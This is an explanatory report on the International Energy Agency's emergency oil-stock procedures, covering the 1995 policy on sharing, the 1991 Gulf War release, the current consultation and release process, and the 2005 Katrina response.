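The decision was meant to work alongside the treaty, whether or not a loss was large enough to activate the trigger. On 22 February 1995 the board agreed that even if a disruption reached the 7 per cent threshold, it would "normally" first consider releasing stocks, restraining demand and other lighter measures, and give them time to work. Oil sharing would follow only if necessary.

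It cited the growth of emergency stocks and changes in the oil market. When the IEA was founded, companies sold most oil under long-term arrangements, and an importer that lost its supplier could struggle to find another. By 1994 spot transactions had grown perhaps twentyfold and made up most of the international oil trade, so a country that lost one supplier could more easily buy from another.

The 1995 decision also requires the Secretariat to give full consideration to planned stock releases and demand cuts when it reports whether a loss has reached the threshold. Suppose a group that consumes 40 mb/d loses 3 mb/d, or 7.5 per cent, and its governments plan to release 1 mb/d from stocks. If the Secretariat counts that oil as supply, the loss falls to 5 per cent and there is no finding. The decision does not spell out this calculation, but it gives the Secretariat a reason to withhold a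 finding while lighter measures are under way.

### What the members gave up

Under CERM, no action follows if members disagree. The IEA's history acknowledges that the procedure "in effect requires a political decision" and so lacks the treaty's "fail-safe" feature. It cites two compensating factors: all members have promised to take some action in a serious disruption, and the treaty's trigger remains available for the worst ones.

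The promise gives governments a lot of discretion, since they can count letting prices rise as a way of reducing consumption. And in 1995, just after the period the history mainly covers, the board weakened the other compensation by making the trigger a last resort.

The 1995 decision is a policy, however, and could not amend the treaty. The treaty does let the board decide whether and when to share oil, as the official explanation says, but a large enough minority could still insist on sharing after a finding. The policy works as long as the Secretariat avoids a finding or nearly every member agrees to wait.

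CERM also protects a single country less than the selective trigger does. A stock release adds oil to the world market, where anyone can buy it, while the trigger gives the affected country a right to a calculated amount. The difference matters less in a flexible market, but it would matter again if an embargo, a damaged port or a lack of credit kept a country from buying.

In return, the members got a system they could use for losses below 7 per cent. The treaty's automatic trigger had not helped in 1979, because the group's losses never reached that level.

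### The case against compulsory sharing

The basic economic objection is that prices already move scarce oil to the buyers who value it most. If officials move it by formula, some will go where it is worth less. Buyers who expect an allocation also have less reason to conserve oil or store it beforehand. And if shared oil is priced below the market, companies will try to sell elsewhere.

The last problem troubled the IEA for years. Its early rules favoured long-term contract prices over spot prices and were meant to prevent "abnormal profits". The oil companies' advisory board pressed for a change in the early 1980s, when it had become hard to imagine companies volunteering oil below the market price. The IEA's board moved towards market prices in 1983 and again in 1994. This removed much of the incentive to evade sharing, but made sharing much less useful to a country whose main problem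 was the price.

GAO also found practical weaknesses. In a 1980 test, some oil disappeared from the calculations, and the Secretariat had to use estimates to settle large discrepancies in the data. Participants did not negotiate prices, although that would have been the hardest part of a real emergency. American antitrust law was another obstacle, because companies that arrange deliveries together can look like a cartel. One foreign or IEA official interviewed by GAO asked what use antitrust laws would be "when the West goes down the drain". The United States sent 20 monitors to the test.

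The Departments of Energy and Justice replied that the test had shown the system worked, and Energy pointed to better data and communication than in earlier tests. GAO was not persuaded. No oil moved in the exercise, so neither side could use it to show how companies would behave with real money at stake.

GAO also concluded that the United States would have to give up oil in most disruptions. In its example, which came from a member of the IEA's staff, all importers lose the same share of their imports and the group loses 9 per cent of its oil. A large country that produces more than half of its own supply loses only 6.25 per cent, so it has to send 128,000 barrels a day abroad. The State Department disputed that the United States would always have to give up oil.

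GAO still thought that sharing served American interests. Without it, the United States would have to compete with its allies for scarce oil, which could damage relations with them. Companies that are sure of a fair share also have less reason to bid up spot prices. Much of the damage in 1979 came from competitive buying, so this last point is a good answer to the claim that sharing can only make matters worse. But a credible promise to release stocks might also calm buyers, so governments may not have needed a compulsory formula.

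### Three possible faults

The high threshold is the simplest explanation for why the trigger was not used, but lowering it might have changed little. A shortage of 5 per cent was enough to cause a severe price shock. If a shortage of that size had triggered a compulsory cut of 5 per cent, members would have owed roughly the cut that they promised voluntarily in March 1979. A binding duty might have produced larger savings, but it would not have stopped companies from filling their tanks. A lower threshold would not have helped Sweden either, because its shortage had already passed the existing one.

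Sweden's case suggests that the burden of sharing oil was one reason the trigger was not used. Sharing would have required every other member to find oil and might have taken three months to work properly. A few conversations with oil companies and a change in Swedish price controls seemed likely to solve the problem sooner. For the governments that would have had to find the oil, sharing was the worse choice even if Sweden was entitled to it.

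Keohane (1982), in *International agencies and the art of the possible*, argued that international organisations matter less as makers and enforcers of rules than as places where governments can reach agreement, and he did not regard the unused powers as a failure. In 1979 and 1980 the IEA worked informally to persuade governments and companies to restrain demand, spread shortages fairly and manage stocks. Keohane's argument fits the handling of Sweden and Turkey well, but it is less convincing for the price rise of 1979, when members also relied on persuasion, with little success. The formal rules may also have helped the informal talks, since companies and governments had more reason to help Sweden if the alternative was compulsory sharing.

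The remaining explanation is that governments did not want to be bound. This is hard to separate from cost, because governments resist expensive commitments more. Keohane and Victor (2013), in *The Transnational Politics of Energy*, argue that energy cooperation succeeds when commitments fit national interests as closely as possible. Stock releases fit those interests better than sharing does. A country that releases stocks can sell its oil at a high price and benefits if the price then falls, while a country that shares must give up oil its own consumers want.

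By 1984, governments had a cheaper remedy in stock releases and knew that the 7 per cent threshold was too high. They could have made releases automatic but chose to require a new decision each time, which suggests that cost was not the only obstacle. They said that nobody could determine the right timing, size and length of a release before seeing the disruption. This is a fair argument against fixing the whole response in advance, but the board could still have agreed on a small initial release that would start by default while governments worked out the rest. Such a rule would have risked wasting some oil on a false alarm. It would also have let the first release begin without a new decision by governments, which they had shown in 1979 they were reluctant to allow.

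## What happened in 1991, when the Executive Director could start a release?

On 11 January 1991, six days before the Gulf War began, the Governing Board approved a plan to make 2.5 mb/d available to the market and let Executive Director Helga Steeg decide when to start it. She started it on the first day of the war. Oil prices fell by a third that day, mostly because the war was going well for the US-led coalition. Buyers took only about half of the oil the United States and Germany offered.

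### Five months without a release

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council banned imports from both countries, which removed 4.3 mb/d from the market. About two thirds of the loss directly affected IEA members, according to the IEA's official history.

The loss, before other producers replaced any of it, was close to the treaty's general trigger. Iraq and Kuwait had supplied 11.4 per cent of the members' imports, and the IEA's stock figures imply that imports covered about two thirds of consumption, so the lost oil was roughly 7.5 per cent of consumption. An article in the oil newsletter MEES, *US Reluctant to Release Strategic Stocks to Dampen Oil Supply Crisis* (1990), estimated that the crisis had cut off over 7 per cent of supply outside the centrally planned economies. But the Secretariat expected other producers to replace enough of the lost oil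 to keep the net loss below the trigger.

On 9 August the board concluded that oil already at sea, high stocks and extra production could cover the loss, so members did not need emergency measures. Steeg activated the IEA's emergency questionnaires the same day, under a standing decision from 1981. American companies needed their government's approval before answering, to protect them from antitrust suits. The approval came eight days later.

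By the end of October the board had met three more times. On 28 September it still found no physical shortage, but it warned that little spare production capacity remained and that winter was coming. It asked governments to "take all decisions necessary, on a standby basis", so that they could release stocks or cut demand as soon as a further shortage began. Delegates to any emergency session were to arrive with their ministers' authority to decide. On 31 October the board noted that every member had made these preparations, but a release still required a new board decision.

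Meanwhile the price of oil had risen from less than $20 a barrel to about $40, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The IEA saw its task as replacing missing oil, not controlling prices. Peter Huggins, a senior IEA official, later argued that prices had reflected fears of losses that had not yet happened.

Critics thought the fear was doing enough damage to justify a release. The US government sold almost 4 million barrels from its reserve in a test sale in the autumn, but the IEA did not join in. An editorial in the trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal, *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* (1990), called this "dawdling" and said it sabotaged the American sale. In *International Energy Agency* (1992), GAO also asked whether an early release would have reduced the economic harm from high prices.

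The best argument for waiting was that members might need their stocks if a war cut off Saudi oil, but a modest release would have left plenty. Company and government stocks in the OECD countries stood at about 3,600 million barrels in January, so releasing 1 mb/d for two months would have used less than 2 per cent of them.

A faster procedure would not have changed the outcome that autumn, because the board was meeting about once a month and could have ordered a release at any of those meetings. It did not order one because it disagreed with its critics about what counted as an emergency.

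### The plan of 11 January

The Security Council had given Iraq until 15 January to leave Kuwait. On 11 January the board adopted a contingency plan for "any possible temporary shortfall" if fighting broke out. It would work as follows:

1. The Executive Director consults the governments and notifies them that the plan needs to start.
2. Each government begins to carry out the measures it has promised.
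3. The board meets within ten days of the notice to assess the situation and decide on any changes.
4. The extra oil and the savings in demand begin to reach the market within 15 days of the notice.

The board could therefore still change the plan before the first oil was due.

All 21 members took part, along with Finland, France and Iceland, which did not belong to the agency at the time. The plan set an amount for each country, in thousands of barrels a day:

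| Country | From stocks | Other measures | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 1,125 | 0 | 1,125 |
| Japan | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| Germany | 169 | 18 | 187 |
| Italy | 74 | 56 | 130 |
| France | 59 | 67 | 126 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Canada | not specified | not specified | 115 |
| Spain | 0 | 62 | 62 |
| 16 other countries | 89 | 191 | 280 |

These amounts add up to 2,495, which the IEA rounded to 2,500. The United States promised 45 per cent of the total. About four fifths of the total was to come from stocks and most of the rest from demand restraint, with small contributions from fuel switching and extra production. Spain, Sweden and Turkey promised no stocks.

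Some of these promises were less firm than others because savings from demand restraint are hard to verify. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil Prices Log Record Plunge Despite War Start* (1991) also reported doubts in the trade press that Canada could provide its 115,000 barrels a day from stocks.

CERM inspired the plan, according to the IEA's history, but the board did not formally use CERM. The main difference from CERM was that the governments agreed on their contributions while the loss was still hypothetical.

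### From the first air strikes to the end of the plan

The air campaign began in the early hours of 17 January, Gulf time. It was still the evening of 16 January in Washington when President George H. W. Bush authorised sales from the American reserve. According to *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (Fitzwater, 1991), Bush made a legal finding that events in the Gulf had caused a potential shortage amounting to a "severe energy supply interruption". The sales followed the IEA plan, but his authority to approve them came from American law.

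Steeg consulted the participating governments by telephone and gave formal notice on 17 January. She told the press that there was no need to worry about physical supplies and that the aim was to prevent a panic. She also said the IEA had no price target.

The board met to review the plan on 28 January, eleven days after the notice. Its expert groups reported that the market still had ample oil and that the plan was "comfortably within the capacity" of the participating countries. The board kept the plan in force because the war could still interrupt supplies. Some in the industry objected that the extra oil would add to a glut and depress prices, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Biggest Oil Spill Tackled in Gulf Amid War, Soft Market*.

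Bush ordered a ceasefire on 27 February, and Iraq accepted the terms on 3 March. Three days later the board ended the plan with immediate effect.

The IEA's first collective action came 168 days after the invasion, but Steeg's notice came only hours after the first air strikes. GAO (1993) noted that the members acted when there was no current shortage, which is hard to reconcile with their inaction in the autumn. The board later said that the crisis had vindicated its rule of acting only on an "actual or imminent loss of physical supplies", but the loss it feared in January never came. The rule worked only in the sense that "imminent" could cover a war that might damage oil facilities.

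### How much oil buyers took

The United States offered 33.75 million barrels, or 30 days at the promised rate. The Department of Energy published the sales notice less than 12 hours after Bush's authorisation, and 26 companies made offers on 28 January. Two days later the department accepted offers from 13 of them for 17.3 million barrels, just over half the amount on sale, according to the department's *History of SPR Releases*.

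Companies bid much less for the high-sulphur crude than for the low-sulphur crude. Energy Secretary James Watkins accepted only offers above 97.5 per cent of the benchmark price because he did not want "bargain hunters" to profit at the taxpayers' expense. The minimum price protected public money but limited the release, since more of the oil would probably have sold at a lower price.

The first American oil left the reserve on 5 February, 19 days after Steeg's notice. Deliveries continued until 3 April, four weeks after the plan ended. Over those 57 days the United States delivered an average of 0.3 mb/d, about a quarter of the rate in the plan.

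In Germany the industry's stockholding body offered its members about 650,000 tonnes of oil products, or roughly 5 million barrels, and they took about half. Japan cut companies' required stocks by four days of imports. This allowed companies to sell another 1.4 million tonnes, or almost 11 million barrels, but did not require them to. Huggins, who described these national measures in 1992, gave no figure for how much of that oil Japanese companies sold. Each offer equalled about 30 days of the stock release its country had promised.

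Huggins argued that the amount on offer mattered more than the amount delivered, because it reassured buyers that they could get oil if they needed it. This is plausible, but the weak demand also suggests the market did not need the oil. The Los Angeles Times' *Impact of the Gulf War* (1991) reported that analysts were already questioning the release on 17 January, when industrialised countries had about 100 days of supply in commercial stocks alone.

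### What moved the price

American crude futures closed at $32 a barrel on 16 January, before traders knew of the attack. The first reports of war pushed the spot price to about $40, but it fell back the same evening as it became clear that Saudi oil facilities were probably safe. On 17 January futures closed at $21.44, slightly below their price on the day before Iraq invaded Kuwait. The $10.56 fall was the largest in one day up to that time.

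Brent, a North Sea crude used as a European benchmark, fell from about $30 to $20.75. The Oil & Gas Journal reported that the price was already falling on news of successful air strikes and a weak Iraqi response when the IEA's announcement sped up the decline. A month later, the journal's editorial *What IEA Has Told the Oil Market* (1991) accepted that the plan had helped but said that it "cannot have contributed much". By January, it argued, high prices had reduced demand, Saudi Arabia and others had replaced the lost exports, and commercial stocks had not fallen as they usually do in winter. Only fear for Saudi production was still holding prices up, and the early air battles removed that fear.

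The IEA's own assessment was fairly similar. Its Standing Group on Emergency Questions concluded that the US-led coalition's military advantage had a "decisive effect" on the market, and credited the plan with a "significant calming effect". The Department of Energy gave the release more credit, saying that markets stayed calm during the war largely because of the swift release from its reserve, together with other countries' measures. But prices collapsed almost three weeks before any oil left the reserve, so the release can only have affected the price on the day of the collapse through expectations.

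Traders had known about the plan since 11 January, yet futures rose from a close of $27.26 two days before its adoption to $32 by 16 January. Anyone who expected Steeg to start the plan when war broke out learned little from her notice, whereas few people had expected the coalition to gain the upper hand within hours. But the IEA's inaction in the autumn may have left some traders doubting that it would release anything. The Standing Group thought the notice had dispelled such doubts, and if so, it would have given those traders new information.

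Prices continued to respond to the war after the plan started. When an Iraqi missile hit Israel on 22 January, Brent rose by $2.90 to $22.15, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil Markets Brace for Price Collapse as Mideast War Rages*. Nobody can say exactly how much of the 17 January price fall was due to the plan, because the military news and the IEA's announcement came within hours of each other, but it was probably only a small part.

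The price may be the wrong test of the plan, which was meant to insure against a loss of Gulf oil. Saudi Arabia reportedly shut down some offshore facilities near Kuwait as a precaution, which may have temporarily cut output by up to 1 mb/d. The plan's full 2.5 mb/d would have more than covered that loss, and the American reserve could have supplied about three times its promised share. But Iraq did little damage to Saudi facilities, so the plan never had to replace a large loss.

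### What Steeg could decide

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| What kind of emergency the plan covered | The board |
| The total of 2.5 mb/d | The board |
| Each country's amount and mix of measures | The governments, in the plan the board adopted |
| When to start | The Executive Director, after consulting the governments |
| Releasing the oil or cutting demand | Each government, under its own laws |
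| Changing or ending the plan | The board |

Steeg could choose only when to start the release. She could not raise the total to 3 mb/d, ask Japan for more when the United States sold less, or stop the release when prices collapsed.

Steeg had less control than it seems even over the timing. The plan was for "hostilities in the Gulf", and some of the governments that had approved it, including the American and British ones, were also deciding whether to attack, so they largely chose the day. She did have some room for judgement, because the plan required her to notify governments of "the need to activate" it and did not start automatically with the first air strike. She could have waited to see whether the war affected oil supplies, but then nothing would have happened unless the board met and decided to act itself.

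The board's decision required "prompt and wide-ranging consultations" but did not say how many governments Steeg had to consult. It did not require their consent, so formally no government could veto the start. The board's chairman, Geoffrey Chipperfield, told reporters that the plan would take effect only on Steeg's order, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Energy Unit Tells Plan to Supply Oil if War Breaks Out*.

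In practice she needed the main governments to agree. The IEA's history describes her telephone calls as an "authorization consultation", which suggests she was asking for approval as well as advice. If Bush had refused to make the legal finding, 45 per cent of the plan would have been missing, regardless of her notice. The events of January 1991 did not show what would happen if governments objected, because they had adopted the plan unanimously six days earlier.

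Letting the Executive Director start the release probably saved little time. Since September the board had been ready to meet at short notice, with delegates who had the authority to decide, and it could perhaps have met within a day or two of the first air strikes. Most of the speed came from settling the national amounts in advance, and the board could have used those amounts too.

But a meeting on 18 January would have come a day after prices collapsed, and a government that did not want to sell its stocks would have had a good excuse not to. Because Steeg had already given notice, the board did not discuss the release until 28 January, the day American companies submitted their bids. Cancelling it then would have meant publicly breaking a promise. Delegation made the release harder to block, but also harder to reconsider when the market turned out to have plenty of oil.

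## How is a stock release decided and carried out now?

The Executive Director proposes the size of a release, and governments have a short time to object. If none objects, the director gives notice, and each government releases its share under its own laws. In 1991, by contrast, the Governing Board fixed the size and left the date to the director. The board approved the present procedure, called the Initial Contingency Response Plan, in October 2002, according to the IEA's *Energy Supply Security* (2014). The plan sets out the flexible approach of the 1980s as a fixed series of steps.

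### From the first assessment to the notice

Kearney (2014), in *Responding to major supply disruptions*, reposted an IEA text that describes the plan. The agency still trains officials to use it, and the IEA's current account adds some detail on the early steps:

1. In the first hours of a disruption, or while one is building up, the Secretariat sends all members a preliminary assessment. This warns them that a collective action may follow.
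2. The Secretariat estimates how much oil the market has lost, how much commercial stock is available and how much spare capacity producers could use at short notice. It asks producing countries and OPEC what they can and will pump, and the Industry Advisory Board gives its opinion.
3. If the Executive Director thinks the situation warrants a collective action, the director sends governments a detailed assessment and an initial response plan. The plan names a volume of oil for the first 30 days.
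4. The director and the deputy director contact the board's members directly. Governments have until a set deadline to react.
5. If members "agree or do not object", the director issues a notice of activation and a press release.
6. Governments report on a questionnaire how they intend to contribute, and begin their measures within 15 days of the notice.
7. The board can meet within days of the detailed assessment to review the situation and consider further steps.
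8. The Secretariat keeps watching the market. In due course it recommends an end to the action and proposes a schedule for rebuilding stocks that have fallen below 90 days.

No numerical threshold determines when stocks are released. Suppose a storm cuts off 1.5 mb/d for two months, or 90 million barrels. If other producers can quickly add 1 mb/d and companies hold 30 million barrels more than they need, the market can cover the whole loss. If producers have no spare capacity and companies' stocks are already low, the market is short by the full 90 million barrels. The Secretariat also considers the season, the quality of the lost crude and the state of ports and pipelines, so two losses of the same size can lead to different recommendations.

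| Step | Who acts | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | The Secretariat | Nobody outside the Secretariat |
| Advice and consultation | Oil companies and producing countries | Neither has a vote, but extra production can make a release unnecessary |
| Proposal | The Executive Director | The director, by not making one |
| Consultation and notice | Governments, then the director | Apparently any government that objects in time |
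| National measures | Each government | Each government, for its own oil |
| Review | The board | The board, which can change or end the action |

The 1984 rules let the board's chair call a meeting, so the board can discuss a release even if the director doesn't propose one. The order of steps is also less strict in practice than in the written procedure. According to the IEA, Birol called governments together in March 2026, the day before they made their decision, although the plan would have allowed him to consult them without a meeting.

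Groups of members may settle their position before the board meets. On the morning of 7 October 2026, representatives of the EU countries discussed a proposed release of oil and diesel, and the board met informally to discuss it at one o'clock (Abnett, 2026, *IEA to meet Wednesday over proposed release of oil, diesel stocks*). Eight days later, the board agreed to speed up the remaining deliveries, including more than 20 million barrels of diesel, according to Xinhua.

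Ending an action can take much longer than starting one. According to the IEA (2023), the board did not formally end the two releases of March and April 2022 until its meeting of 21-22 June 2023.

### Does silence count as consent?

The phrase "agree or do not object" implies that a government consents if it says nothing by the deadline. The IEA seems to have worked this way in March 2026. MBIE's *Advice on New Zealand response to a proposed IEA collective action* (2026), a briefing to the minister from the New Zealand ministry that handles energy, reports that the IEA had asked all members to indicate "whether they object" by 1 am on 12 March in New Zealand, or 1 pm on 11 March in Paris. Ministers were due to discuss the proposal only five hours before the deadline.

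The same briefing contains a stricter version, in which members "need to endorse" the action by that time. MBIE's *Background on the International Energy Agency* (2026), which officials sent to ministers the next day, explains that the agency decides by consensus, so all members must support a decision. The ministry asked its minister to agree rather than relying on silence.

These descriptions are compatible if silence counts as support. A government that doesn't reply, for example because it is undecided or between ministers, would then not delay a release, but an objection probably would. None of the three texts mentions a vote or explains what follows an objection. Because the board usually works by consensus, the director would presumably have to change the proposal or take it to a meeting.

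Under the treaty, activation is the default, and stopping it takes at least 23 countries. The present procedure instead requires a fresh decision by governments, which a single objection may be enough to block. Counting silence as agreement makes that decision easier to reach.

An objection would block a collective action, in which every member has to take part. The other governments could still sell their own oil, since members can use their stocks in a domestic crisis and need only inform the Secretariat. The power to block a collective action could matter more if members fall out. MBIE had noticed more geopolitical disputes at the IEA over the previous two or three years, particularly since the Trump administration took office, though these concerned renewables, membership and relations with China more than oil stocks.

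The director has more influence over the size of a release than Steeg had in 1991, because a government with a few hours to answer is more likely to accept the proposed figure than to negotiate another. But any government can now object to the figure before the notice goes out.

### Twenty-four hours or a couple of days

In a guide to its response system, the IEA (2012) said it could complete the consultation "within 24 hours, if necessary". The 2014 book said the IEA had done so before. In its current account, the agency expects the consultation and the resulting recommendations to take "a couple of days".

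The older figure is the time the IEA could achieve in a hurry and the newer one is the time it expects to need, so the difference doesn't show that the system has become slower. Neither is a legal limit. The treaty gives governments up to eight days to stop a finding, but under the present plan the director sets the deadline for each consultation, and the only requirement is that it allow the "maximum reasonable" period.

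Both figures also leave out the time before the consultation and the time after the notice. The consultation starts only when the director has decided that action is warranted, which may be hours or months after the first loss of oil. After the notice, governments have 15 days to begin their measures, and opening a tender on the last day is enough. This commitment is weaker than the one in the 1991 plan, under which the extra oil itself was supposed to start reaching the market within 15 days.

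### Why the IEA responds to lost supply and not to price

The IEA says that prices do not trigger a collective action, and gives two reasons in the 2014 book. First, prices can rise for causes that a temporary release cannot fix, such as years of growing demand. Second, high prices encourage companies to invest in production and drivers to buy more efficient cars, so a government that keeps pushing prices down may make the next shortage worse.

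The size of the stockpile is another reason. In 2012 the IEA calculated that its members' 1.5 billion barrels of public stocks would last about a year at 4 mb/d. The 1.1 billion barrels left in October 2026 would last about nine months at that rate. If governments used that oil to hold down a price that strong demand had raised, the price would go back up when the oil ran out, and they would have nothing left for a war.

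Even so, supply and price are harder to separate than the slogan suggests. The treaty's founders worried that importers would be physically unable to get oil, but the 2014 book acknowledges that this is now an outdated way to think about a shortage. In a free market, a loss of supply raises the price until demand falls to match supply, and anyone who can pay that price gets oil. The harm comes from how far the price has to rise, and the stated purpose of a release is to balance supply and demand at a lower price than the market would otherwise reach. MBIE's officials were more direct in 2026, when they gave their ministers "downward pressure on prices" as the reason to support the release.

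So the rule limits which causes members respond to, but the effect they want is still a lower price. If the price of a barrel rises from $80 to $120, members can release oil if the cause is a war that has closed a strait, but are supposed to keep it if the cause is a boom in Asian economies. The rule is harder to apply when traders fear a loss of supply that hasn't happened. The IEA's description covers "actual or potentially severe" disruptions, so the Secretariat can recommend a release in such a case, but the description doesn't specify when it should.

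### How the members divide a release

Each member contributes to a collective action in proportion to its share of the group's total oil consumption. Suppose the members use 40 million barrels a day and the director proposes releasing 60 million barrels over 30 days. A country that uses 2 million barrels a day accounts for 5 per cent of consumption, so it would contribute 3 million barrels, or 100,000 barrels a day.

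The duty to hold stocks is based on net imports instead, so the same share of a release is a greater burden for some countries than for others. If the country imports all its oil, it must hold at least 180 million barrels, and releasing 3 million uses up one and a half days of cover. If it produces half its oil, it has to hold only 90 million, and the same release uses up three days.

New Zealand's share of the 400 million barrels in March 2026 was 1.577 million, or 0.39 per cent. The ministry proposed to provide it by cancelling about a fifth of the country's tickets for oil held abroad. The companies holding the oil could then sell it, and New Zealand would stop paying their monthly fee. It would have to buy new tickets later at an unpredictable price.

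The formula is a starting point, and governments often depart from it. Japan has twice as many consumption votes as Germany under the treaty, a rough guide to their oil use, but it offered about four times as much oil in March 2026. Japan offered 80 million barrels and Germany 19.5 million, according to Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026). In 2022, members offered more than the 60 million barrels they had agreed on for the first release, as the IEA reported a few days after the decision. The formula would matter more if offers fell short, because it would show which country had offered less than its share, but the plan contains no way to make that country release more or to make others fill the gap.

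Members set the total before they know exactly how each country will deliver its share. In 2026 the IEA wanted indicative national plans the day after the decision, but New Zealand asked for more time. The board met on 18 March to review the plans. The IEA called the action "voluntary", which MBIE took to mean that members could choose when and how to contribute. They could release stocks, cancel tickets, lower companies' obligations or cut demand, but the ministry thought the treaty obliged New Zealand to do one of these.

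### Whose signature releases the oil

In most member countries one minister is responsible for releasing emergency oil, and the legal basis varies.

In the United States, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act allows the President to order a sale from the reserve after finding that either a "severe energy supply interruption" or American obligations under the IEA treaty require it. The act defines such an interruption as a national shortage of significant scope and duration that could do major harm to safety or the economy.

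Article 20 of EU Directive 2009/119/EC requires each member state to have procedures for releasing its emergency stocks quickly. When an IEA decision is in force, governments may use the stocks to carry it out without the European Commission's permission, but they must notify the Commission immediately. Without an IEA decision, the Commission consults the governments and can authorise a release if there is a major disruption. A government may also act first in a particularly urgent case or a local crisis, releasing only the amount it needs immediately. The Commission then sets a reasonable time for refilling the stocks.

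According to the IEA, Japan's Oil Stockpiling Law lets the Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry lower the stocks that companies must hold, normally 70 to 90 days' worth, and release the government's own oil. The minister can use both powers in local shortages after natural disasters as well as in global disruptions.

Some countries have tied their laws more closely to the IEA. In Hungary and Italy, an emergency declared by the agency is itself a ground for the ministry to release stocks. The German government normally has to declare that energy supply is in danger before it can restrict demand, but not when it does so to meet its obligations under the treaty. In Turkey, by contrast, a national commission must decide before companies can draw on their compulsory stocks. In 2022, New Zealand's Cabinet gave one minister standing authority to carry out releases, so the full Cabinet did not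 have to decide on the tickets in 2026.

### Sales, loans and lowered obligations

After the collective decision, each government settles the details of its contribution, issues a decree or public notice and offers the oil. In most countries this takes two to seven days, according to the 2014 book. Physical delivery then takes one day to three weeks, so the whole national stage can last from three days to four weeks. Oil stored overseas may need up to six weeks to reach the country that owns it, although a government can shorten this by swapping it for oil closer to home.

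A sale permanently transfers public oil to a buyer. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States invite bids, while France, Spain and several others sell at the market price. South Korea's government sets the price itself. Bidding takes time, and a minimum price can leave oil unsold, as in the US sale of 1991.

With a loan, a company takes oil now and returns it later, usually with some extra barrels as payment. The Czech Republic, Finland and the United States sometimes use this method. The government does not have to find money to refill the reserve, but the company has to take oil off the market to repay the loan, which is a problem if the disruption is not over by then.

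The third method is to lower the stocks that companies must hold, by a percentage or a number of days. Companies can then sell the oil this frees as usual, at market prices. Most governments that rely on industry stocks do this, and some, such as Poland's, can also order companies to draw down their stocks. Without such an order, companies may keep the oil if they expect prices to rise. In March 2026 governments promised 271.7 million barrels from government stocks and 116.6 million from obligated industry stocks, according to IENE's *Emergency Stockpile Oil Coming Soon to Iran-Wracked Markets, IEA Says* (2026). Delivery of about 30 per cent of this oil therefore depended largely on companies' choices.

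The IEA gives a range of one day to three weeks for all three methods. Lowering obligations should be near the short end, because companies often keep the oil in the same tanks as their working stocks. A sale by tender is likely to be near the long end, as the American sale was in 1991. A loan can avoid some of the bidding, but the oil comes out of the same caverns through the same pipes, so a loan probably saves days rather than weeks.

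How soon released oil can be used also depends on where it is stored and what type it is. On 15 March 2026, four days after the members' agreement, the IEA said that stocks in Asia and Oceania would be available immediately and those in Europe and the Americas at the end of the month. Crude oil must also be refined before it can be used as fuel. EU countries must keep at least a third of their required stocks as refined products, which cost more to store but are more useful if a disaster has shut refineries or import terminals. The American reserve is almost entirely crude.

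### Exercises and country reviews

The IEA holds a two-part emergency exercise about every two years. In the first part, it emails governments without warning, describing an imaginary crisis and proposing a response. They usually have 24 hours to react and, if they accept the proposal, must then say what they would contribute. This tests whether the Secretariat can reach the right officials and whether those officials can get an answer from their governments in time.

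The second part takes place in Paris over two days. Delegates watch mock news broadcasts acted by IEA staff and work out in small groups how to respond. The delegates include newly hired officials, experienced negotiators, oil company experts and guests from countries outside the agency. According to OECD's *Emergency Response Exercise (ERE)*, a main benefit is that the system keeps working when staff change jobs. Members are not required to attend, but usually all of them do.

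The IEA ran seven exercises between 1976 and 1992 to test the treaty's system for sharing oil. They took many weeks and required much more work from companies than the present exercises do. The present exercises are better practice for a quick decision about stocks, but governments don't give up any oil in them. A delegate who answers within 24 hours in an exercise might need much longer in a real emergency if the finance minister wanted to keep the oil.

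Country reviews assess whether a government could carry out its promise. They began in 1979, and each member now has one every five or six years. After the country's officials answer a standard questionnaire, a team from the Secretariat and two or three other member countries spends a week with them, in person or online. According to the OECD's *Emergency Response Reviews (ERRs)*, the team checks whether the country holds enough oil and reports its data properly, and assesses its emergency policies for oil, gas and electricity. The Standing Group on Emergency Questions then asks the country to accept the team's recommendations, and the next review checks what the country has done about them.

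Officials from each country sit on about four review teams per cycle, so they learn how others organise their releases and get some idea of whose promises to trust. But the reports on individual countries and the evaluations of the exercises are confidential. The public can look up each month how many days of imports a country's stocks would cover, but not whether reviewers thought it could release the oil in time.

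## How fast did the board act in 2005, 2011 and 2022?

The plan of October 2002 had its first real use in 2005, when members agreed on a release four days after Hurricane Katrina hit the United States. They took about four months to respond to the loss of Libyan oil in 2011, and five days to respond to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The formal steps took a few days at most in each case. The 2011 response was slower mainly because it took longer for all the governments to be willing to release oil.

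### Hurricane Katrina, 2005

Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and cut off 1.5 mb/d of oil production and 2 mb/d of refining capacity, according to the IEA. Wholesale petrol there rose from $75 to $135 a barrel, as Glick notes in *A Look at the IEA 2011 Release of Strategic Oil Reserves*, a paper for the French think tank Ifri.

At 7 p.m. on 2 September 2005, Executive Director Claude Mandil gave notice that all 26 members would offer 2 mb/d for an initial 30 days, or 60 million barrels in total. The IEA later said that members had agreed unanimously within 24 hours, once they knew how bad the damage was. Glick, citing a 2007 IEA book, gives the time as ten hours.

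This was about as easy a case as the board could face. Nobody doubted the damage, and the country that needed help was the largest member. A storm had caused the damage, so no government had to worry about offending an oil exporter. The president of OPEC had also promised more oil.

The national contributions totalled 2.1 mb/d. Stockdraw made up 94 per cent of this, and the rest was split evenly between demand restraint and extra production. North America offered 52 per cent of the total, Europe 30 per cent and the Pacific members 18 per cent, in line with their consumption, according to the IEA.

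The offer didn't fit the shortage very well. Members knew that petrol would help most, but about two thirds of the oil from stocks was crude. The closed refineries could have processed 2 mb/d of crude, more than the 1.5 mb/d of lost production, so refined fuel was probably scarcer than crude. European countries offered 317,000 of the 369,000 barrels of petrol a day. A longer discussion would not have helped much, since the American reserve held almost no refined fuel.

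The board met again on 15 September, a day after the United States made clear that it now had enough fuel, according to Reuters (2005). The board kept the plan but chose not to extend it beyond 30 days (Frost, *IEA leaves emergency oil release unchanged*, 2005). After the meeting, Mandil said in *Statement By Claude Mandil IEA Executive Director* that oil had begun to flow "immediately".

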